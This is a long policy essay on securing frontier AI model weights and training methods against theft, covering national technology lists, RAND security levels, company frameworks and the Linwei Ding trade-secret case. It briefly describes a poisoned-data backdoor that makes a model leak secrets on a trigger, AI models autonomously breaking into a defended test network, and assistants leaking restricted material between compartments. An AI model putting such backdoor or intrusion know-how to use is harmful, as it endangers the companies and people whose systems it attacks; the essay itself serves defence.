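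The strongest protection in the American rule came from the security conditions attached to storage abroad, especially the limit on how fast data could leave. The licence requirement alone would have made no difference to a thief. In AGORA's text, if someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the data centre had to replace open access with a narrow, carefully checked API. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for a 2-terabyte file the limit is about 127 kilobytes per second, which is slower than most video streams. Almost any ordinary network connection to the weights would have exceeded it.

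But those conditions applied to approved data centres and to certain storage abroad. A company that kept its weights on its own servers in California wasn't exporting them, so it didn't have to meet the conditions. American frontier developers do much of their most sensitive work at home, so the rule left out some of the places a spy would most want to enter. China's draft has the same limitation, since a model that stays in the country doesn't need an export licence.

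Both governments also left API access open, which leaves distillation open too. There were good commercial reasons for this, because companies earn much of their money by selling access. But as a result, some of a model's abilities can leave the country without a licence or a break-in.

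## Using a broad national technology list

No US export control entry covers model weights any more, but AI is still on the White House's critical and emerging technologies (CET) list. Several other governments also keep lists of sensitive technologies. The consequences of listing a technology range from almost nothing to a long prison sentence for anyone who leaks it.

### From 18 categories to 14

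*The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) counts 15 categories in the August 2026 list, but the official list, in Appendix A of the strategy, has 14. The previous version, the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024), had 18.

Only two of the four lost categories were dropped outright. These were gas turbine engines and human-machine interfaces, which included virtual reality. The other two were merged into existing categories, with materials joining manufacturing, and robotics and uncrewed vehicles joining AI. Clean energy is still a category but now covers only nuclear power. The number of subfields is a better measure of the list's length, and it fell from about 120 to 87. Sensing alone went from 14 subfields to four, losing entries such as "building-sector sensing".

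The White House also cut data centres and cloud services from the list. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR from the US critical* connects this with the strategy's advice that agencies should spend money where private investors don't. Technology companies are already building data centres at enormous expense, which is a good reason to remove them from a research budget but a poor reason to stop protecting them, since they hold the model weights.

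The entry for AI and autonomy in the White House list now has these 12 subfields, slightly shortened here:

- perception, recognition and sensor fusion
- planning, reasoning and decision-making
- robotics
- foundation models, including language models and "world systems"
- multi-agent systems and swarms
- autonomous systems for land or sea surface, air, space and cyber operations
- autonomous command and control
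- identification and authentication of AI agents
- interpretability and control
- adversarial robustness and AI security
- techniques for next-generation systems, such as continual learning, in which a model goes on learning after its main training
- distributed and privacy-preserving machine learning

The list's AI entries don't include assets such as weights, checkpoints or data pipelines, and "AI security" appears only as a research topic.

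The new list is vaguer about training methods than the old one. The 2024 entry named reinforcement learning, which companies use to train reasoning models, and "synthetic data approaches for training, tuning, and testing", which was about as close as the list ever came to naming a data pipeline. The new list drops both phrases. "Foundation models" can be read to include these methods, so officials probably don't think they are less worth stealing. But the 2024 list gave companies slightly more guidance on what to guard.

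Stan's main complaint is that the list leaves out open-weight AI. This omission matters if the list is meant to promote American technology, but it hardly matters for protecting against theft.

### Following one file through the system

According to Tom's Hardware, federal agencies use the CET list when they write export rules, screen foreign investment, vet research proposals and set research budgets. The 2024 version described a more limited role, in which agencies "may consult" the list but nobody was to treat it as a priority list for policy or funding. The weights of an unreleased model that an American company has trained with its own money can serve as a test case for all four uses.

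The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review or block foreign investment deals. Cleary Trade Watch's *Updates to the Critical and Emerging Technologies List Signal Refinement of Focus* (2024) suggested that investing in a business involved with listed technologies could trigger a compulsory notification to CFIUS. But the legal trigger depends mainly on whether a company's technology would need an export licence, which the CET list doesn't determine. Now that the export entry for weights is gone, the weights alone would not normally trigger a filing. This could change. The law firm Diaz Trade Law, writing on Mondaq, expects the 14 categories to guide an expansion of CFIUS's powers, though it calls the strategy "a roadmap, not a rulemaking". Even with broader powers, CFIUS would review a company only when a foreign investor wanted to buy a stake in it.

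The strategy is most active in research vetting. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) reports that it calls for automated vetting of proposals for agency-funded research and continuous monitoring of funded projects. But as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* explains, such policies generally apply to federally funded research, and this company has no grant. The strategy also proposes more counter-intelligence support for research centres, including private ones, which might benefit the company. Its example is an FBI-led team that brings together quantum experts and security officers from several agencies. A similar team for AI could tell the company who was trying to steal its model, which would help it more than a place on the list.

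Vetting a whole field also takes many people. In May 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not checked academics' disclosures of foreign funding and affiliations because it had not requested the staff to oversee more than 27,000 research awards (C4ISRNET, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*, 2026). The department has since ordered its AI office to find automated tools for the job. These may well clear the backlog, but they will be less help against an agent who lies on the disclosure form.

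The list at most influences export rules. Mondaq's *White House Releases Updated Critical and Emerging Technologies List* notes that the list may inform the separate legal process the Commerce Department uses to identify emerging technologies. AI was on the CET list both when the department added its entry for model weights and when it deleted that entry, so being on the list evidently didn't determine the export rules.

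The list's most direct use is to guide funding, but that funding pays for research rather than security. According to MeriTalk, agencies should give the 14 areas priority in partnerships for early- and mid-stage development and leave most later work to private companies. An agency could require security measures as a condition of funding, but this company isn't taking any agency money.

The CET list therefore puts no obstacle in the way of a spy who breaks into the company's network. The strategy does include a warning that potential adversaries are trying to steal American technology, and protecting that technology is one of its four aims. More specific rules may follow, because the White House intends to coordinate a detailed plan for each technology, and each plan should "account for competitor moves and countermoves". A plan for AI could name weights and training methods. MeriTalk points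 out that the plans have no deadline.

### The Pentagon's shorter list

In November 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary in charge of research, cut the department's critical technology areas from 14 to six, a deeper cut than the White House made later. The six are applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics (supplying troops who are under attack), quantum and battlefield information dominance, directed energy, and hypersonics. ExecutiveGov's *Emil Michael's 6 Critical Tech Areas* (2026) reports that each area now has one senior official in charge and a set of projects with deadlines. Michael told Congress in May 2026 that the six areas "mandate how the Department allocates its investments, talent and leadership".

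A list of six priorities, each with a named official, is a sensible way to make a large organisation concentrate because it gives people a reason to turn other work down. A list of 14 doesn't show which priority should come second. ExecutiveGov credits the six areas with results, especially in lasers and applied AI, although it was promoting a conference on the subject.

Technologies cut from the Pentagon's list can still be targets for spies. Microelectronics was one of the earlier 14 areas and isn't one of the six, but foreign intelligence services want chip designs as much as they did before. A mature technology may need no new research money even though losing it would be disastrous, and a promising new field may deserve a lot of money before it has any secrets. The Pentagon's AI entry is about using AI, so a company's method for training a better model could fall outside it completely.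 The Department of Defense's *Science and Technology (S&T) Program Protection Maintaining Technology Advantage (MTA)* shows that the department separates setting research priorities from protecting technology, and describes a separate directorate responsible for balancing the promotion of critical technologies with their protection.

The budget argument for a short list doesn't apply here either. Entries on the CET list or the Pentagon's list don't draw on any security budget, so removing some wouldn't free resources to protect the rest. Removing them also wouldn't redirect spies to other targets, because being listed never made an asset harder to steal.

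### Countries that attach consequences

Britain uses its list to monitor acquisitions. Under the National Security and Investment Act, anyone who acquires a large enough stake in a company active in one of 17 sensitive areas must get the government's approval first. Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021* explains that an unapproved deal is legally void and that the buyer may face criminal charges.

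AI is one of the 17 areas. The current definition covers companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A company with a general-purpose language model might wonder whether it is covered. In 2025 the government proposed to cover AI development more generally and exclude firms that only use ordinary AI products. Some respondents thought the draft was still too broad, and some asked for a threshold of computing power. In the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the UK Government promises to limit the entry to entities that "create or modify the AI systems themselves", with exemptions for routine changes, but the planned revisions don't include a computing threshold. The revised entry would cover fewer of the many companies that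 use AI, and it would be clearer to the few whose models a foreign state might want. The new wording had not reached Parliament by September 2026.

Broad entries have produced many notifications but few interventions. In the year to March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth NSI Act Annual Report*. It reviewed 1,220 notified deals, called in 54 of them for a full assessment and issued nine final orders. Only one order blocked a deal, which concerned graphene, a form of carbon with military uses. Most of the orders concerned advanced materials and data infrastructure, and AI was not among the leading sectors. Buyers linked to China accounted for about 2 per cent of accepted notifications but a third of the orders, so the buyer's identity seems to matter far more than the sector when officials decide where to intervene. A broad list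 makes sense if it is meant to let officials see the deals and decide which buyers are a concern. But it gives them a lot of work, and the median wait before a compulsory review starts has risen from seven working days to 11.

The British government can also attach security conditions to the deals it approves, and these have typically included information-security controls and limits on transferring intellectual property or data. But notification is compulsory only for share purchases. A foreign company that licenses a model's weights or buys a dataset is acquiring an asset, and the government can review that deal only if it hears about it and chooses to step in. It did so in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision-sensing design to a Beijing company, which is probably the closest Britain has come to an AI case.

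Canada attaches its list to research grants. Since May 2024 the federal granting councils have refused to fund a project that aims to advance one of 11 sensitive research areas if anyone on the team has ties to one of about a hundred named institutions, most of them Chinese. The area for AI and big data includes machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing, with no threshold. This entry is as broad as the American one, but the list of institutions makes it workable, because a grant officer can check a name much more easily than decide whether a project matters to national security. The policy doesn't cover researchers who merely use AI in their work. It also doesn't protect private laboratories that don't apply for grants.

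South Korea goes furthest in connecting a list to security. Its industrial technology law sets a minimum sentence of three years in prison for leaking a "national core technology" abroad, and since July 2025 the maximum fine has been 6.5 billion won, or several million dollars. The law also requires organisations that hold such a technology to set up protected areas and control who enters them. Entries have to be exact to carry these duties, and many are, such as the one covering design and process technology for DRAM memory chips at 30 nanometres or below. In 2025 the list had more than 70 technologies in 13 fields, but AI was not one of the fields, so the chips in an AI company's servers could have better legal protection than the model running on them.

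Taiwan reserves its heaviest penalties for trade secrets involving listed technologies. Mao, Yu and Tien (2026), in *Investing In... 2026*, give the maximum sentence as 12 years in prison, with fines of NT$5 million to NT$100 million. Parliament passed the law in May 2022, but the new penalties had no effect until the government published the list in December 2023 (Taipei Times, 2023). Spies faced the old penalties for that year and a half because officials were still drafting the list.

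The first Taiwanese list had 22 items, some as specific as chipmaking at 14 nanometres. An item announced in late 2024 covers AI chip design (Taipei Times, 2024), so it protects hardware designs but not models. Prosecutors brought the first charges under the law in August 2025, over chipmaker TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Because the list entry was exact, nobody had to argue about whether that process was sensitive enough.

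A drafter who names technologies one by one has to keep adding them, so a list of exact entries can still grow long. Taiwan's list had grown to 42 items by late 2025, according to Chuang and Chan's *Taiwan expands list of core national technologies to strengthen trade secret protection*. DIGITIMES describes a November 2026 proposal to expand it to 46, which would more than double the original number within three years.

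| List | What being listed leads to | AI entry | Duty to secure the asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, CET list | Attention from agencies, mostly in research funding | A whole field with 12 subfields | None |
| Britain | Government approval for buying a stake | Certain uses of AI, soon anyone who creates or modifies AI systems | Only as a condition of a deal |
| Canada | No grant for teams tied to named institutions | A whole field, including machine learning | None |
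| South Korea | Minimum prison term for leaks abroad | No AI field in 2025; exact entries for chips | Yes |
| Taiwan | Up to 12 years in prison | Design of AI chips | Indirect, through trade secret law |

The duty in Taiwan is indirect because the law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. If a company leaves a chip design on an open server, the heavier penalties may no longer apply to its theft. None of the four foreign lists seems to have led to a public case over a stolen AI model, so they are better evidence of how governments can use a list than of whether a list protects models.

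### What breadth is good for

The best argument for a field-level list is that it can include things nobody knows how to define yet. Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* (2026) describes four levels of priority in the strategy. The last is for technologies that might upset the strategic balance after a future breakthrough, including artificial general intelligence, quantum technology and biotechnology. Nobody can write a measurable test for a system that doesn't exist, but an intelligence agency can still watch for foreign interest in the people working on it. The American agency that tracked attempts to steal defence technology used the old list of militarily critical technologies in much the same way.

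Broad wording can also cover unexpected developments in the near term. A phrase like "foundation models" would have covered the language models that the satellite-image entry of 2020 missed, and it will cover their successors for a good while. The British government similarly kept its chip entry "intentionally broad" after some respondents asked for cuts, because it thought a more specific entry would leave "significant gaps".

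A third argument is that one public list gives many agencies a common vocabulary, which would help when a grant officer, an investment reviewer and an FBI agent all come across the same technology. This is less convincing in practice because American officials in 2026 were working with the White House's 14 categories, the Pentagon's six areas and an outbound investment programme that covers five technologies. Taiwan had a similar problem. Kim Mi-yong, a former American export control official, told a forum that the wording of Taiwan's technology list didn't match its export law (Taipei Times, 2024).

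Lists written by agreement among agencies also tend to be long. Experts from 18 federal bodies worked on the 2024 CET list by naming subfields that their own organisations considered potentially critical. Agencies had little reason to object to each other's entries, since adding them did them no harm. This probably explains why a national security list includes sensing for buildings, health and transport.

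The objection to a field-level entry is that a laboratory can't use it to decide which files to guard. Suppose a security officer at an AI company has three files: the weights of an unreleased model, the rules for filtering its training data, and the weights of a small chatbot that answers questions about staff holidays. Both models are foundation models, and the filtering rules help to make one, so the CET list gives the officer no reason to treat the three files differently. Yet a foreign intelligence service would value the first two highly and have no use for the chatbot. An officer who tried to protect everything that "foundation models" might include would have to protect most of the company.

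The complaint is right, but it applies to using field-level lists to tell a company which of its assets to protect, which they do badly and don't have to do. An investment reviewer or a counter-intelligence officer can start from a field and then look at the buyer or the suspect, but knowing the field doesn't help an AI company choose among its assets, because they are all in that field. Taiwan's government recognised the problem when it published its first list. It planned to take an inventory of the technologies covered and then notify the companies that had them, according to ThePrint. An American version would need someone in government who knew what the leading AI companies had, and the companies would have to trust that person with a description of their best secrets.

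## Choosing what to protect inside an AI company

No public list names a particular AI company's files and ideas, so each company has to write its own. The leading developers' published security commitments all start with model weights, partly because one large file is easy to keep in a few places and to monitor when it moves. When Anthropic activated stricter protections in May 2025, for example, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. RAND also pointed out in 2024 that employees can use a model through an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights.

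A cap on outgoing data does not protect a training technique. At the limit of 127 kilobytes per second implied by the 2025 American rule, a 2-kilobyte note explaining the technique could be sent out in about a sixtieth of a second, and an employee can also memorise it.

### RAND's two frameworks

RAND's studies of weights and of insights are the most detailed public guides for a company writing a register. Both list the ways a thief might get the asset, assess which classes of attacker could use each one, and describe five security levels, one for each class of attacker. A company at level 3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders, and a company at level 4 should be able to stop most state operations.

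| | Weights (2024) | Insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 32 interviews, plus workshops | 20 participants, half of them at a two-day workshop |
| Routes for theft | 38, in nine categories | The same 38 plus six more, in the same nine categories |
| Main defence | Keep the file on few machines and restrict how people reach it | Divide knowledge so that each person sees only what they need |
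| Storage at level 2 | Servers only, never laptops | Laptops too, with encryption |
| Starting point | One asset to isolate | A company that already protects its weights and adds measures on top |

Four of the six new routes involve watching or listening: drawing a researcher into conversation, spying on an office from outside, spying from inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The other two are former employees who take their knowledge with them, and poisoned training data that makes a model reveal secrets when an attacker triggers it.

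Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held their workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, ten more sent in answers, and the researchers interviewed eight experts at length. Participants judged whether each class of attacker could use each route and whether the proposed defences would work. The researchers compared these two sets of judgments to get "gap scores", which showed where a draft level was too weak for its attackers or stricter than it needed to be. They also searched the literature for documented cases of espionage and intellectual property theft.

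These scores are weaker evidence than they look. Experts answered yes or no for each route, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score means most participants thought an attack was feasible, not that such an attack usually succeeds. The study lists eight participants with expertise in security engineering or leadership but only one in AI research, so the people who would have to work under the restrictions had little say in judging how burdensome those restrictions would be. The workshop also took place before AI models became good at breaking into well-defended networks.

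The study doesn't rank the measures within a level either, so a company with a small budget can learn what full protection at level 3 includes but not which measures to buy first.

### What each level adds

The levels are cumulative, and each one also assumes the matching level of protection for weights. The table gives the main additions for insights.

| Level | Meant to stop | Main additions | Effect on daily work |
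|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that watches important computers and the network for intruders | Very small |
| 2 | Lone professional hackers | Sharing on a need-to-know basis, encrypted laptops, exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices | Noticeable |
| 4 | Most state operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, isolated networks, shielded rooms, travel rules | Changes how the company operates |
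| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Separate buildings, one compartment per person, no remote work, security clearances, perhaps living on site | Severe |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company that has found a much cheaper way to train models. A researcher on the data team needs to know how well the method works with different kinds of data. If the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole training recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher saves it on a laptop.

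At level 2, the head of the training team sends a summary instead, because the question doesn't require the full recipe. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert, because these two teams have never exchanged material. At level 4, two people have to approve the summary, and the researcher's copy carries a unique mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe. The request goes through an administrator, and the answer comes back on a storage device that two people have to supervise.

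The example makes a good case that compartments limit theft. A spy who takes over the data team's computers gets the whole recipe if there are no compartments, but at level 2 and above gets only a summary. The example is less convincing about research, because it assumes that a summary will answer the researcher's question. A researcher who wants to know why the recipe fails on some kinds of data may need the details that the summary leaves out.

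The cost rises most sharply between levels 3 and 4. Defence contractors already work under conditions similar to level 3. Level 4 requires changes to buildings and a system for vetting staff. Both take time, so the study advises companies that may need level 4 to start early.

### Compartments and their effect on research

Dividing secrets among groups of employees reduces how much a company can expect to lose to leaks. Sella Nevo gives the example of fifty employees, each of whom the chief executive trusts 98 per cent. If all fifty know every secret, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them leaks everything. If they are split into five groups of ten, each knowing a different fifth of the secrets, the chance that something leaks is still 64 per cent, but it is only 18 per cent for any one group. On average the company then loses 18 per cent of its secrets instead of 64 per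 cent, and the chance that it loses all of them is about one in 5,000. The lower chance of losing everything matters most if the five parts are useless to a thief separately, as parts of a training recipe may be.

The calculation assumes that people can do their jobs with a fifth of the knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that limiting each person to one compartment would be especially hard in AI research.

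Much of what outsiders know about compartments at the laboratories comes from the press. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted access to its most sensitive projects. While the company was developing its reasoning model o1, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared office space. Access at first tended to be all or nothing and later became more selective. The newspaper had reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. The delay keeps methods from rivals but gives researchers less to show for their work.

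Anthropic shares some sensitive material widely among its staff. The public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's security and safety goals, omits certain details about its intellectual property and current defences, but every full-time employee can read the full version. Anthropic has a good reason to share the goals, since it wants them to help departments coordinate. However, sharing the full version this widely also means that a foreign intelligence service needs to recruit only one employee to get it.

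None of these reports measures how much compartments slow research, but Anthropic has tried to find out. In February 2026 it proposed a small mock-up of its main work under extreme security, and its *Previous goals* describes a plan that included isolated networks and physical controls. By May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but it still built prototypes and ran workloads in them to test the loss of productivity. It put little effort into the physical controls. The October update gives no figure for the loss, but says that Anthropic plans to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. That is probably easier than isolating research, because running a finished model requires fewer people to exchange ideas.

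### Whether a few crown jewels are enough

RAND has doubts about guarding only a few crown jewels, mainly because valuable ideas spread easily. AI tools add another problem, since a coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may show a restricted technique to an employee who isn't cleared for it. From level 4 upwards, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban coding assistants that run on outside systems, but a company's own assistant can also leak information between compartments. The problem has grown since the workshop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by April 2026 the company was using so many autonomous agents internally that traditional access controls no longer suited them.

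The study still leaves room for short lists. At level 5, it reserves some of the strictest rules for "the most sensitive compartments" and requires clearances only for specific insights, so someone has to choose those compartments and insights. The warning applies to a company that guards its weights and leaves everything else open. A better plan is to give all research the basic protections and keep a short register of the items that also need the strict ones.

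Anthropic's recent work follows the first half of that plan. In April 2026 it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which protects any training code on those machines as well as the weights. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The company lost a few months of product work, much less than it would lose by permanently restricting its researchers.

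The study's example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights depends on the company believing that spies are more likely to go after the weights. This makes sense if the company mostly fears that terrorists or criminals will run a stolen model. It makes less sense against China, which can use stolen methods and whose intelligence services would easily get past level 2. The two-level gap is hard to justify for a company's best unpublished methods, though it may be fine for the hundreds of lesser ones.

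Strict protection for insights and weak protection for weights would not work either, because a thief can learn some of the methods from the weights.

### What companies and laws name

Two sets of rules now affect what companies publish about their security. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. Neither set of rules specifies which of RAND's security levels companies should reach.

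OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both sets of rules. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a RAND level for each dangerous ability a model might have, up to level 4 for a model that could automate AI research.

| Document | Assets it names for protection | Attackers | Assets it doesn't name |
|---|---|---|---|
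| Anthropic's scaling policy and roadmap | Weights; the roadmap adds model training | Most attackers today; teams backed by leading states as a recommendation for the whole industry | Unpublished methods |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Weights, training data, customer data | Network, device and personnel risks | Unpublished methods |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Weights | From lone hackers to most state operations, depending on the model | Unpublished methods, training data |
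| EU code of practice | Unreleased weights and the infrastructure around them | Outsiders not working for a state, insiders, and others the company expects | Unpublished methods, training data |
| SB 53 | Unreleased weights | "Internal or external parties" | Unpublished methods, training data |

All five documents name model weights, but none lists unpublished training methods as a separate asset. The main reason is that these documents are about catastrophes, not about stopping a rival state from catching up in AI. The stolen weights of a dangerous model could help someone build a weapon straight away, which a stolen training method could not. The companies also have commercial reasons to protect their methods anyway, and they would be foolish to publish a list of them.

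Lawmakers also adopted the companies' focus on weights. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The companies then wrote new documents to comply with those rules.

SB 53 also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company wouldn't have to report a spy who copied a model if no one was hurt. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a definition that would cover any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights.

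### Promises about states

Anthropic's promises to protect against states have become weaker. Its original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats covered by the security standard it was about to apply. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

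Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 for any developer whose models can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It also recommends restricting what insiders can do, including the chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone, because if one careful developer stopped to improve its security, the least careful ones would set the pace. This worry is reasonable, but the model weights remain exposed in the meantime.

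That recommendation may soon apply. One of the policy's tests is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. In its October 2026 assessment, METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times at Anthropic, though the two measures may not be exactly comparable. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its main goal for hardening its internal systems is due by 1 July 2027, which could be several months too late.

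OpenAI has a similar problem. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, but according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that the company was rewriting the framework.

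### Attacks are getting cheaper

RAND classifies attackers by how many skilled people an operation needs and how much it costs, and AI is changing both. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The institute had built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

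At that price, RAND's weakest class of attacker, a hobbyist with $1,000, could pay for five attempts, and a lone professional with $10,000 could pay for almost 60. Real attacks would be harder, because nobody was defending the network, a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, and the institute had turned off the models' safeguards. A hobbyist can't easily get a model without safeguards, but a state that had stolen the weights of a model like these could remove the safeguards itself, which is another reason to rank those weights near the top of a register.

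Evidence from real attacks also supports this. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individual attackers.

If each attempt takes almost no resources, even a weak attacker can try to steal everything a company has. A company then can't rely on being too minor a target, so the basic protections that cover all its systems become more valuable. Defenders can use the same models, and Anthropic already has its own models look for weaknesses in its isolated test environments. But AI doesn't help much with preventing a researcher from talking too freely at a conference.

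### Help from the state, and its price

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation. The agencies may share threat intelligence, help vet staff, test defences by attacking them, and improve data-centre security.

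The memorandum defines AI security broadly, covering chips, servers, cloud services, data pipelines, data-labelling systems, models and applications. Unpublished training methods are missing from this list too, although a generous reading of "AI models and systems" could include them.

The case for accepting government help is that a company can't do some of these things alone. It can hire guards and buy encryption, but a government is better able to check whether a job applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that levels 4 and 5 may be out of reach without government support. Government help would also provide some of the security that companies have too little reason to buy.

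The argument against strict security is that it would disrupt the companies' work. At level 5, only people within one country's clearance system could see certain insights, and the company couldn't routinely share them with foreign staff. AI laboratories recruit from all over the world, so some would have to shut out people who helped invent the methods. The most expensive measures may also be unnecessary. At the RAND workshop, participants from the intelligence world mostly considered soundproof and shielded rooms essential against states, while some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

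Companies may also hesitate to give the government so much access. The same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this provision as aimed at companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company in such a dispute has reason to worry about letting the government vet its employees and inspect its data centres.

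Threat intelligence and help with vetting seem worth accepting, since they take little of researchers' time and a company can't get them elsewhere. The strictest measures are justified only for the few assets at the top of a company's register.

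## Checking the lists against known and alleged thefts

Only a handful of thefts and alleged thefts from AI companies are public. They are too few to settle how long a list should be, but they show what people have targeted. This section checks each one against four lists: one that names only model weights, as the former American export entry did; China's draft, which adds training know-how, chip designs and computing clusters; the White House's CET list; and a company register that covers weights and algorithmic insights. Some of these lists didn't exist at the time, and others wouldn't have applied in law, so the test is only whether their wording covers the asset.

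### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 as a software engineer. He worked on software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use for AI, run efficiently in large data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He copied the files' contents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

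Within a month of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent five months in China from October 2022 and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. That November he sent Zhisuan colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

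Google first noticed an upload in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier uploads. Google found those at the end of the month, when it searched his network history after learning that he had appeared at a Beijing investor conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It also found that another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door to make it look as if he was at work.

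Published counts of what he took differ, mostly because prosecutors found more as the case went on. The first indictment, in March 2024, mentioned more than 500 files, according to the US Department of Justice. The second, in February 2025, raised the number to more than 1,000. At trial the prosecution presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages and identified 105 documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

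The second indictment sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Two covered Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and the machines built around them. One covered Google's GPU machines, and one covered a chip on a network card that moves data quickly between computers. The other three covered the software for the TPUs, the GPUs and the network card. None covered model weights, training data or training methods. Ding's job also gave him access to confidential information about the AI models that ran on these machines, but the seven categories don't include it.

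### What the courts decided

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Unlike the other offence, economic espionage requires the thief to know or intend that the theft will benefit a foreign government or someone acting for one. When Ding tried to have the charges dismissed, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the foreign government doesn't have to sponsor the theft, according to Courthouse News. But prosecutors still had to prove what Ding knew or intended.

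Their evidence was that he had cited Chinese national AI policies in a presentation for investors, planned to sell services to state-controlled bodies, and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. In the application he promised to help China reach "the international level" in computing infrastructure. But the documents in the indictment date from November and December 2023, after the thefts he was charged with had ended in April.

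On 20 August 2026 Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. He saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. At most, by late 2023 Ding intended to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

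On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports that Ding was also fined $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500. Chhabria considered the standard range of zero to six months too light for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Atkins (2026) reports that in August Chhabria had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Perhaps both descriptions are fair, since Ding copied files for almost a year but seems to have achieved very little with them.

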